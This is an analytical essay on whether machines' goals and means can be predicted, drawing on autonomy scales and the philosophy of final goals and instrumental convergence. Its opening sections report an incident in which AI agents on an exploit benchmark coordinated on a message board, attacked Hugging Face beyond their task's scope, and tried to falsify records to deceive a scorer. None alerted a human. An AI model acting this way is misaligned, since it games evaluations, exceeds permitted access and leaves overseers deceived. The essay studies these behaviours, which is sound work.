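Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaws. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work for how they had obtained each flag. They therefore put much effort into deceiving a check that OpenAI was not using. Some hoped to learn how the scorer worked from material on Hugging Face.

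From the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked, METR and Redwood concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to understand or gain access to the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI, in contrast, wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR and Redwood's figures are somewhat uncertain because AI agents did the classifying, the investigators had no time to check it in detail, and, as they admit, the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

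METR and Redwood found evidence against Fortune's (2026) late-July report that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent refused to take part for this reason, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, noted that its task was impossible and that others were taking part, and decided to continue.

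That last reason is similar to the bad history that models inherited in Menon and colleagues' experiments. More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, most of them soon after they found it. The causes OpenAI lists include messages between agents, the impossible tasks and the models' persistence. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings when the expected tools did not work.

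### An unforeseen means or a different goal?

OpenAI described the incident in two ways in August. In its technical report, it called the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests, which makes the attack an unexpected means to the goal OpenAI had given them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called the same actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which suggests that the agents were pursuing a different goal.

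Both descriptions can be accurate, because the answer depends on how broadly one describes the goal:

| If the agents' goal was to | The attack on Hugging Face was |
|---|---|
| Attack the target through the named flaw | A departure from the goal |
| Produce the flag | Unnecessary, because they could already do so |
| Get a passing score | An unforeseen means |
| Help all the agents on the board to pass | An unforeseen means |

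Whether a machine's goal was predictable depends on how broadly the goal is described, which is a difficulty for the whole classification. After any surprise, someone can defend the claim that the goal was predictable by describing it more broadly. If the dispatching software leaves eight parcels in the depot, they can say its goal was to have no late deliveries. If it then deletes the delivery records, they can say its goal was to have a good-looking report. If the description is broad enough, every machine has the goal of doing whatever its design leads it to do, and no behaviour could count against the forecast. Conversely, if the goal includes every detail the operator had in mind, even an unexpected left turn means that the machine had a different goal.

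One way to avoid this is to settle the description of the goal before the machine starts. OpenAI had done so, since its instructions ruled out every method except using the named flaw. By that description the agents pursued a different goal, and that description matters to someone who has only the instructions to rely on.

Another way is to ask which description would have predicted what the agents did when circumstances changed. Formal measures of goal-directedness use the same idea. The incident supplies some evidence. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the target programs, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found no connection, so it was probably treating the attack as a means. An agent whose goal was to use the named flaw would also have had no reason to fake a record of using it. "Get a passing score" therefore fits much better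 than the goal OpenAI wrote.

Some agents also ran risky experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, in order to give the others information. Several wrote that they were doing it for the group, or for their "peers". An agent that only wanted a passing score for itself had little reason to do this, unless it thought its own chance was already gone, as some did. OpenAI suspects that the cooperation came from training in which agents worked together through an official tool, and that it carried over to a setting where they had separate tasks. If so, this part of the incident resembles the case of the agent that ran past the coin.

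A reader of one investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation. The system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. The reader was right about how the actions were connected, but took "the task" to mean the score. An operator who had predicted only that the agents would try hard to complete the task would not have expected them to attack another company.

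Someone at OpenAI who had read enough of the models' reasoning during training might have predicted that they would aim for the score. But OpenAI discovered how much the cheating had increased only when it looked back after the incident. As at Knight Capital, perhaps nobody at the time knew enough to predict the goal that was actually pursued.

### What an operator can do

An operator can write limits into the goal. The courier firm could tell its software to minimise late deliveries and to deliver every parcel the same day. If the software complies, this rules out the empty van but leaves the route open, so limits make the goal more predictable without fixing the means. Clear wording also helps. The forceful prompt greatly reduced drift in Arike and colleagues' tests, and Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini stuck to its goal much better when the prompt explicitly told it to use the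 whole budget, including the shares it already held. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that its customers use.

But the ExploitGym instructions already contained a clear limit, and the agents spent days trying to get around it. They tried to falsify records because they believed something would check whether they had obeyed the limit. A limit can therefore make a machine's means harder to predict if the machine treats it as one more obstacle to a passing score, because the machine then has a reason to hide those means.

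The operator can instead restrict what the machine can do, which doesn't rely on the machine's goal. This lets her rule out whole classes of actions, as with the robot vacuum cleaner that can't climb walls. For an AI agent, she can remove network access or limit how long it works.

Such a forecast is reliable only if the barrier holds. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no open access to the internet, but they got it through software that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. OpenAI then removed that software from the research environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. Such restrictions may leave an agent without the tools it needs to do its job. They can also encourage the behavior they are meant to prevent. OpenAI's models had learned to probe their surroundings most when the tools they expected were missing, and most of the agents that joined the message board had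 tasks they could not complete. An operator who tightens the restrictions should therefore check that the job is still possible, and give the agent an acceptable way to report that it isn't.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects the "standard model" in AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it (Wright and Sparks, 2023, *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*). His objection, which he calls the King Midas problem, is that people can't state their objectives precisely enough to rule out harmful results. Russell wants machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off.

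Some invented numbers show why. A van is considering a short cut through a street market. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the firm would approve, in which case the short cut is worth 1 to the firm, and a 20 per cent chance that the firm would be horrified, in which case it is worth −10. Taking the short cut without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Staying on the main road is worth 0. If the van asks, it takes the short cut only when the firm approves, which is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of an action to the firm,

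$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the value of letting the firm decide, and the right side is the best the van can do alone. If the van is already certain of *U*, the two sides are equal, and even a slight disadvantage to asking will stop it from doing so. The argument also assumes that the firm knows what it wants and answers correctly.

The firm could expect a machine of this kind to stop and ask when a plan might be unwelcome, so unpleasant surprises would be rarer. But the firm could no longer predict the van's immediate goal from the address it had typed in, since the van might conclude that the firm wanted something else. Delivery by noon would also be less certain, because the van might spend the morning waiting for an answer.

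Uncertainty alone probably would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had correctly worked out that OpenAI didn't want the attack, but they continued. Russell's machine would have stopped, because its only objective is to do what people want, but developers would first have to train a machine that actually has that objective. The objective would be another specified goal, and a machine could learn it wrongly, just as an agent learned to run past a coin.

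Wright and Sparks agree that machines should be uncertain about people's ends, but they think Russell leaves unclear what kind of uncertainty is needed. They add that people sometimes want pointless or bad things, and argue that a machine should be able to judge for itself which ends are worth pursuing. This is attractive in the emergency-room test, because a machine with good judgement would treat the sickest patients first whatever the hospital told it. But the hospital could then predict the machine's goal only if it could predict the machine's judgement.

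## Systems whose goals cannot be predicted

People watching an autonomous van leave a depot may not know where it is going. The van may be choosing its own destination, it may be following instructions that only its owner has read, or its steering may have failed, leaving it with no destination. The watchers know equally little about the goal in each case, but they can still predict very different things about the van.

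### Machines with goals of their own

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose work with Rino Falcone described an agent's freedom over means, contrasts executive autonomy with motivational autonomy in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). An agent has motivational autonomy when its goals are its own, and an ordinary delivery van lacks it. An agent that has it can still work for others. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) quotes Adam Smith's remark that the butcher provides our dinner out of regard for his own interest. Similarly, a van with motivational autonomy might deliver every parcel on its list because it wanted the fee. The firm could change the van's behavior only by giving it a reason to do something else.

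According to Castelfranchi, evolution or a designer supplies some of these goals, the agent learns others, and it adopts still others from orders and norms that it could have violated. He lists reasoning only as a source of means. But an agent can learn a new end, for instance when it starts to pursue a subgoal for its own sake.

The computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno tried to define exactly what an agent needs in order to have goals of its own. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, arrange everything in the world on three levels:

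| Level | What it has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Features and possible actions | An empty coffee cup on a desk |
| Agent | Also a goal, possibly someone else's | The same cup when it holds someone's coffee |
| Autonomous agent | Also a motivation | A factory robot that decides when to work and when to recharge |

A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead an agent to adopt goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno need motivations to explain where goals originate. The cup gets its goal from the coffee drinker, but if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would have no beginning. Some agents must therefore generate their own goals.

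In a second paper, *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995), they describe how an agent might do this. It keeps a store of goals that it knows about, and a function scores each set of goals by how well it would serve the agent's motivations. The agent adopts the set with the highest score:

$$G^* = \arg\max_{G \subseteq B} \; m(M, G_0, G)$$

Here *B* is the store, *M* is the agent's motivations, *G*<sub>0</sub> is the goals it already has, and *m* is the scoring function. Their example is a robot that fits tyres to cars and has motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. If fitting tyres scores 5 in the morning, recharging 2 and resting 1, the robot fits tyres. If its battery is low by the afternoon and recharging scores 7, it goes to the charger without being told to.

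This account is clear, but it makes autonomy rather easy to achieve. A robot vacuum cleaner also returns to its charger when its battery runs low. Engineers gave both machines the goal of keeping their batteries charged, and Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe allow in *Autonomy* that an agent's motivations can be innate. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig objects to a similar model in which a fixed order of preference ultimately determines which goals the agent picks. He regards the goals in that model as merely subordinate.

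In *Autonomy*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook on the ethics of AI, Wheeler sets a higher standard. He starts from three questions that the philosopher Margaret Boden asks about the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour. Has the agent's own experience shaped them? Did they emerge within the agent, or did a designer impose them? Can the agent reflect on them and change them? Each answer is a matter of degree, so an agent can be more or less autonomous in each of these three respects.

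In a well-known computer simulation of emergence, each virtual bird follows three rules: don't get too close to your neighbours, don't get too far from them, and fly at about their speed. The birds form flocks that hold together as they go round obstacles, although no part of the program describes a flock. Wheeler points out that slime moulds organise themselves too, so emergence isn't enough for autonomy.

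He thinks a fully autonomous agent must not only score high on all three questions but also be able to arrive at its own plan for its life and revise that plan in the light of experience and evidence. He admits that this raises hard problems, such as what makes a plan the agent's own and whether the agent has to be conscious. He suggests that machines might make progress with Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, because some researchers think that brains revise values this way. But to apply Bayes' rule to a value, a machine must estimate how likely an experience would be if that value were correct, so it must already have some standard for what makes a value correct.

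### Would a rational machine ever change its final goal?

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and that its other goals serve. Several writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hold that a rational machine would never change its final goal. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument:

1. A rational agent judges every possible action by how well it serves the agent's current final goal.
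2. Changing that goal is one of the possible actions.
3. After the change, the agent would work towards something else and would probably achieve less of the old goal.
4. The current goal therefore counts against the change, and there is no higher goal to count in favour of it.

Suppose that a machine wants as many paper clips as possible and can make a million a year. If it came to want staples instead, it would make no paper clips. It judges the change by the number of paper clips, so it rejects it. More generally, let *U* be the current goal and *V* a possible replacement, and let *π<sub>U</sub>* and *π<sub>V</sub>* be the best ways of acting for each. Then

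$$U(\pi_V) \le U(\pi_U)$$

because *π<sub>U</sub>* is by definition the way of acting that achieves the most of *U*. This assumes that a machine's goal affects the world only through what the machine does. If a rich customer could read the machine's goals, and would build it ten more paper-clip factories on condition that it sincerely wanted staples as well, then the machine would have a reason to change.

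Bostrom uses the paper-clip machine to show why the argument is alarming. If such a machine became far more capable than people, it might turn everything in the universe into paper clips. The argument is also a reason for hope, because a machine whose final goal was to serve humanity would never give up that goal.

One objection is that people do change their final goals. Someone may give up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the argument reply that she never had a well-defined final goal, because evolution and society have left people with competing impulses, and that engineers need not build machines that way. Another objection is that only a stupid machine would fill the universe with office supplies. Defenders answer that this is a human judgement, which a machine need not share. Totschnig finds both replies somewhat convincing.

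Totschnig himself objects that a machine's goal depends on how it understands the world. The machine would have to decide whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip once there is no paper left and nobody to clip it, and its answer would depend on what it had learned about words and purposes. Technical definitions don't remove the problem. Scientists define the metre in terms of light, vacuum and seconds, and those terms depend on physical theories that might turn out to be wrong. A machine given a goal about phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released in burning, would have to work out what to do when no such substance exists. Totschnig concludes that nobody can foresee how a learning machine will come to understand its goal, and that for practical purposes this reinterpretation counts as full autonomy.

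The first conclusion seems right, but the second doesn't follow. A driver working out which of two Church Streets the sender meant is not choosing her own goal, even if nobody can predict what she will decide. The same is true of a machine trying to work out what its makers meant by "phlogiston".

Totschnig has another argument, which he considers incontrovertible. A machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal needs support from some value and is irrelevant without that support. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it.

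Totschnig's argument moves too quickly from understanding to motivation. People who know that their fear of spiders has no justification often remain afraid. A machine might know everything that philosophers have written about justification and use it only to predict what philosophers will say. The argument is more plausible for a machine whose goals depend on its own judgements about what is worth doing, but whether a machine is like that depends on its design and training as well as on its intelligence. On The Ethics Blog, Pär Segerdahl writes that he suspects Totschnig of picturing future AI as a version of ourselves, though Totschnig criticises others for picturing it as a version of today's machines.

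The computer scientist Louise Dennis identifies a different weakness in the finality argument. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a reply to Totschnig, she observes that the argument assumes perfect foresight. A machine that would never knowingly change its goal may still change it by accident, because its model of the world is incomplete. Many machines also don't look for the best possible action. A machine with little time may settle for an action that is good enough, and that action might alter its goals.

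The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler also question the logic in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any of its goals. Defenders can answer that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to drop it.

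The finality argument is strongest for an ideal machine with a precise goal and full knowledge of the consequences of its actions, but an operator can't rely on the argument for a real machine. For example, when GPT-4o mini drifted from reducing emissions towards making profits, there was no sign that it had considered changing its goal and decided to do so.

### Would an autonomous machine have to be ethical?

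*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) argues that a machine able to choose its own goals could not choose terrible ones. Hooker and Kim think that AI researchers confuse autonomy with independence, which is merely freedom from human control. An autonomous choice needs a rational basis, so a child who answers "five" to "What is two plus two?" and calls this his autonomous choice has made a similar mistake.

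Hooker and Kim base their argument on Kant. Behaviour counts as an autonomous action only if the agent has coherent reasons that can explain it. Since reasons are the same for everyone, an agent that acts on a reason must accept that anyone else with that reason may do the same. Suppose that a machine lies whenever lying is convenient. If everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer be convenient, so the machine's reason is incoherent. Hooker and Kim conclude that a convenient lie is not an autonomous action. They allow some lies, such as lying to the police to hide Anne Frank's family, because that lie would still serve its purpose if everyone in the same position told it.

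The test depends on finding the machine's real reason. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren for non-emergency patients, following a separate rule for each route and hour of the day. Each rule applies so rarely that other drivers would still make way even if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason behind all the rules is that sirens save time. If every ambulance used its siren for that reason, drivers would start to ignore sirens, and sirens would no longer save time.

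The weakest step in Hooker and Kim's argument is the claim that unethical reasons can't explain an action. "He wanted the money, and lying was the quickest way to get it" seems to explain a fraud, even though not everyone could succeed by the same method. If Hooker and Kim are right, a machine that cheats people is not truly autonomous, but they accept that a merely independent machine can still be dangerous. They recommend building machines that are autonomous in their sense, which would have to give coherent reasons for their actions, and they call the task "extremely daunting".

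A machine that met a standard of honesty would be easier to predict. Someone who knew that it met the standard could rule out convenient lies and broken promises without knowing what the machine was trying to achieve.

### A fixed goal that the observer does not know

The watchers at the depot can predict a lot about the van with sealed orders. It will keep to the roads, avoid collisions and recharge before its battery runs out, because it must do these things to reach almost any address.

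Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals call for the same means. Bostrom's list of such means includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources. Arbital's entry on instrumental convergence describes a visitor to a distant planet who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. She doesn't know what the aliens were making, but she can guess that the pipes carried materials and the cables carried power, since many kinds of manufacturing need both. If the machine were still running, she might also predict that it would repair a broken cable.

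Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose that the alien machine sends a vehicle into a tunnel that forks. The left branch leads only to chamber A. The right branch leads to a hall, from which the vehicle can enter chamber B or chamber C. It can't turn back, and it will stay in whichever chamber it enters. The visitor knows that the chambers are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the vehicle, but not which is which:

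| Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

If she considers the six arrangements equally likely, she should give the vehicle a two-in-three chance of going right. The theorem applies whenever the final outcomes left open by one action include a copy of those left open by another. For any assignment of values to the possible states, in at least half of the ways to rearrange those values, an agent that cares enough about the long run does at least as well by keeping the larger set open. If the left branch led to an off switch and the right branch to nine chambers, and all ten outcomes had different values, switching off would be best in only one arrangement out of ten.

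The theorem counts possible goals but doesn't show which of them a machine is likely to have. Developers don't choose goals at random, and a courier firm may build a van that strongly prefers to switch off at six o'clock. The count also depends on how the observer divides up the outcomes. If chamber A contained five rooms that the vehicle valued differently, the left branch would become the more likely choice. The original theorem covers only agents that act optimally, although Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended it to many others in 2022.

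The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he asks what an observer could predict about a rational agent with randomly chosen desires. The observer could not assume that the agent would take a barrel of fuel if it found one, because an agent that could want anything might equally want the barrel to stay where it is. Gallow finds that the agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and prefer choices that give it more choices later, but he finds no similar tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources. In his view, these findings give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe.

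Christian Tarsney takes a position between these two in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He thinks the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may not help much with prediction. An observer often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a workshop may be worth more than a pile of money to a machine that builds things, but less to one that trades shares. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

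Gallow's point about the barrel is strongest when the observer knows nothing, which is rare. The visitor to the alien planet can see that the machine runs on electricity and has kept itself in repair, so she can reasonably expect more repairs. But she can predict only the general kind of thing it will do, whereas she could predict each movement of a cart on a single track.

### Machines with no goal

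Nobody can predict where the ball will land on a fair roulette wheel, but the wheel has no goal. Luck and d'Inverno class a robot that has power but no goal as an object, like the empty cup, because it could use its motors only at random. Defenders of the finality argument hold that a system without a well-defined goal will either do nothing or act arbitrarily. RandomBlue, the imaginary chess player that picks its moves by chance, would also be hard to predict, even though it would have no goal.

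As with pinball, some results are still predictable. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning one-euro bet on a single number pays 35 euros. The casino therefore gains an average of 1/37 of a euro, or about 2.7 cents, on each bet. From a million such bets on separate spins, it can expect to make about €27,000, with a 95 per cent chance of making between about €15,600 and €38,500. By Luck and d'Inverno's definition, the wheel becomes the casino's agent when the casino uses it to pursue its own goal of making money, just as a cup becomes an agent when someone fills it with coffee.

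Random behaviour can also be a means to a goal. Wheeler notes that an agent may sensibly leave a choice to chance so that a competitor can't predict it. A good program for rock, paper, scissors picks each move at random with equal probability, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. Someone who saw only a list of its moves couldn't tell the program from a roulette wheel with three equally likely outcomes.

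She could tell them apart by changing the rules. If a win with rock counted double, a program that calculated its best strategy would start playing paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each, while the wheel's pattern would stay the same.

### Choosing a goal and being hard to predict

A person can choose her own goals and still be easy to predict. Suppose a retired nurse thought about what to do with her time and decided to spend every Saturday at a food bank. Nobody told her to, and she would stop if she came to believe that the food bank did more harm than good. Her friends know where she will be next Saturday, and they can predict that she would look for another food bank if this one closed.

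Choosing one's goals is therefore a different property from having unpredictable goals, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Others can predict the goal | Others cannot predict the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses it | The retired nurse | A stranger who is deciding what to do with her life |
| Someone else chooses it | A van with a known address | A van with sealed orders |

The roulette wheel does not belong in this table because it has no goal. Luck and d'Inverno's robot belongs with the nurse, if it belongs in the top row at all. A foreman who could read the robot's scores would know when it was about to stop fitting tyres.

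Wheeler adds Dennett's point that someone can control an agent through its circumstances while the agent remains self-governing. The manager can probably get the nurse to come to the food bank on a Sunday by telling her that it is short of volunteers. She still decides for herself, and the manager relies on knowing how she decides.

The two properties often go together. An agent that is still working out what it values may surprise everyone, including itself. The nurse is predictable partly because she settled most of her values years ago and her friends have had time to learn them. A new machine that could revise its values would have no such history.

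An operator who can't predict a machine's goal shouldn't conclude that the machine is choosing it. The machine may be following orders or malfunctioning, in which case she may only need to find out who gave the orders or have it repaired. If it is choosing, she needs to know what it values and what might lead it to choose a different goal.

### Do any present systems set their own goals?

In 2025, Yamada judged many AI systems to be only weakly autonomous, but this was a general observation, not the result of tests. Totschnig claims only that a fully autonomous machine is possible, not that anyone could build one now. Wheeler describes a superintelligent machine with its own goals as still fictional. According to Dennis, even researchers who build systems that choose among several goals had no widely accepted way for such a system to add new ones.

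Some researchers nevertheless say that their machines generate goals. They call such machines autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". A simulated robot of this kind might set itself the task of stacking two blocks, practise until it succeeds and then pick something harder. Its designers usually build in a permanent criterion for choosing tasks, such as how quickly the robot is improving. Luck and d'Inverno's robot has the same structure, except that its built-in motive is hunger rather than curiosity.

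An early example with a language model was *Voyager* (2023), in which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 play the building game Minecraft. The researchers set the final goal in their prompt, which told the model to discover as many different things as possible. The model proposed its own next task, such as making a better tool, and wrote programs to carry it out. This is still weak autonomy, because the model chose only subgoals.

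The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case. Several of them seemed to pursue the goal of helping the group, which nobody at OpenAI had given them. If that goal came from earlier training, as OpenAI suspects, it was a learned goal in Castelfranchi's sense. The agent that refused to take part apparently judged a proposed goal by some other standard.

Training may have supplied that standard too, but people get many of their values from their upbringing, and we still usually say that they choose their own goals. Wheeler's condition is instead that the agent can revise its plans, and the values behind them, in the light of experience and evidence. A single refusal doesn't show this. None of these examples comes close to the better evidence we would get from a machine that changed one of its values for a reason it could state, kept to the new value in unrelated tasks, and changed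 it back if the reason turned out to be false.

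## How the categories compare with other scales of autonomy

Even if no current machine clearly chooses its own goals, people regularly call driverless taxis and AI agents highly or fully autonomous. They usually mean that a person has little left to do. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) traces scales of this kind back to the factories of the 1950s and the undersea robots of the late 1970s. Most rank machines on a single ladder, with no human operator involved at the top. Newer schemes measure other things, such as who controls a program's next step or who can withdraw a machine's authority to act. None of them directly measures whether anyone can predict a machine's goals and means.

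### How much people have to do

The best-known scale comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which grades cars from 0 to 5. At Level 2 a car can combine several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the car needs no driver in those conditions, and at Level 5 it doesn't need a driver in any conditions.

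*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts this scale to AI agents. Its levels depend on how far a system can act without direction from its principal, the person or organisation it works for. At A.0 the system can do only what the principal dictates, and at A.1 it can do one task by itself. At A.2 it can do several, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks alone and needs the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

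On this scale, a Waymo driverless car scores A.4. AlphaGo, the Go program, scores only A.3 because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. Its score doesn't depend on how surprising its moves are.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the complexity of goals separately. An agent at the top of that scale can generate its own goals without limit, which is the closest their scheme comes to strong autonomy. But it must also be able to handle every lower level of complexity. The imaginary cart that picks its own stop on a single track would score low, because the goal it chooses is very simple.

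Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent's developer has designed it to work without its user. They name each level after the user's role. To illustrate the levels, they imagine giving one agent the same request five times, for help with understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
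|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important step |
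| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The agent has the same model, tools and computer in every row. Feng and colleagues conclude that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run all day without supervision, while one with many tools might keep stopping to ask for advice.

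One proposed way to find an agent's level is to let it attempt some tasks alone, then give it more and more help until it reaches a required success rate. An agent might need help because its developer told it to wait for permission or because it isn't good enough at the job, and this test could fail to distinguish the two.

### Who controls the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades software by how much it controls its own operation. At the lowest level, a program prints a language model's output, which has no effect on what the program does next. One level up, the output determines which of the programmer's paths the program follows. At the "tool call" level, the model chooses a function and its inputs. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, although people still decide which functions exist.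 At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

On this scale, the fixed workflow for correcting a clinic's reminder dates, in which the model only supplies a correction, belongs near the bottom, and the coding agent that does the same job belongs at the top. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the more control an agent has, the less human programming determines what it does. Their scale is therefore a good guide to whether a developer can list a program's steps in advance.

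The scale is a poorer guide to what happens within each step. A program at the bottom can still surprise its user, because language models often give inconsistent answers, and an agent at the top might write much the same ten-line script every day.

Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They argue that nobody should develop such agents, because that freedom could let them override human control. A coding agent in a sealed test environment fits the top level of their scale but may not meet this stricter definition.

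### Eight scores instead of one

Porter and colleagues object that a single number combines characteristics that can vary independently. For example, a Level 3 car needs a human ready to take over, but a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale doesn't. A low level can also make a system sound safe when its surroundings change too quickly for its operator to keep up.

INSYTE, their alternative, gives a system eight scores from 0 to 5. Two describe its design: how little of its behaviour engineers have specified, and how well it adapts. Two describe the range and complexity of what it does, and two describe the variety of its surroundings and how fast they change. The last two describe its independence from human intervention and from human oversight. These can differ, because a machine may rarely need help while the law requires someone to watch it constantly. The scores have 6<sup>8</sup>, or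 about 1.7 million, possible combinations, and a chart with eight axes displays each one as a shape.

Porter and colleagues' underspecification score, which measures how little engineers have specified, comes closest to the predictability of means. A system scores 0 if engineers have written all its requirements as rules. It scores 3 if it has learned most of them from labelled examples, or by trial and error in a fully specified environment, and 5 if people have mostly given it high-level objectives.

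The score measures how people made a system, which is an imperfect guide to whether anyone can predict it. A single line of arithmetic whose output nobody can forecast forty steps ahead would score 0. A thermostat that has learned when its owner gets up would score higher, although the owner may predict it easily.

### Who can withdraw the authority

In the theoretical preprint *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on behalf of a principal, who created it by an act of authorisation and can revoke it. An agent is autonomous even if its maker gave it all its goals, as long as the maker then gave up authority over them. A self-driving car is not autonomous, however well it drives, if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

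Ferreira distinguishes a mandate from ownership. For example, a software company might run an agent for a customer who holds the mandate. The customer could end the agent's authority to act for her, and the company could switch the agent off.

To count as an agent at all, a system must also have lasting commitments, perceive its situation, do some weighing of what matters, choose among permitted actions, and receive feedback that can change its behaviour. A thermostat does not qualify because it only compares the temperature with a target. Ferreira calls it a "delegated system" because the householder sets the target and can change it, which makes the target a minimal mandate.

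On this definition, autonomy depends on the machine's relationship with people. A machine could become autonomous because its principal gave up the mandate, even though its software had not changed and its goals and means were as predictable as before.

### Is a genie the same as a machine with weak autonomy?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides possible superintelligent machines into four types. A tool is software that does a job without being an agent that pursues goals. An oracle answers questions. A genie receives a high-level command, carries it out and waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-range objectives in the world.

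A genie is much like the courier's van because someone else names the result, so every genie has at least weak autonomy. But some machines with weak autonomy are not genies. Suppose a government tells a machine to keep the country's rivers clean from now on, by whatever lawful means it thinks best. The machine never waits for another command, so it is closer to a sovereign, but its goal is as clear as the van's. Bostrom's paper-clip machine is also a sovereign with a known goal. Genies and sovereigns differ in the breadth and duration of their tasks, which do not determine who chose the goal or who can predict it.

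A genie's goal may also be hard to predict. Bostrom points out that a genie ought to follow the intention behind a command, because a literal reading could be disastrous, so the operator has to predict how the genie will interpret her. He suggests that the genie could describe the likely results and ask for confirmation before acting, which would let her foresee the main consequences without knowing every step. He adds that a sovereign could do this too.

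Tools and oracles are not always predictable either. A tool that searches widely for a solution may find one that its users never imagined, and someone who could predict an oracle's answer wouldn't need to ask the question.

### Six systems compared

The table below applies each scheme to the same six systems. The chess engine is playing a game on someone's behalf, and the self-play learner is a program that learns a board game by playing against itself. The three INSYTE scores are, in order, underspecification, independence from intervention and independence from oversight.

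| | Thermostat | Chess engine | Supervised self-driving car | Driverless taxi | Coding agent | Self-play learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator can predict | Goal and means | Goal only | Goal only | Goal only | Goal only | Goal only |
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Observer (5) | Observer (5) | Collaborator (2) | Approver (4) | Any, by design | Observer (5) |
| Autonomy level (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | A.1 | A.3 | A.2 | A.4 | A.3 | A.3 |
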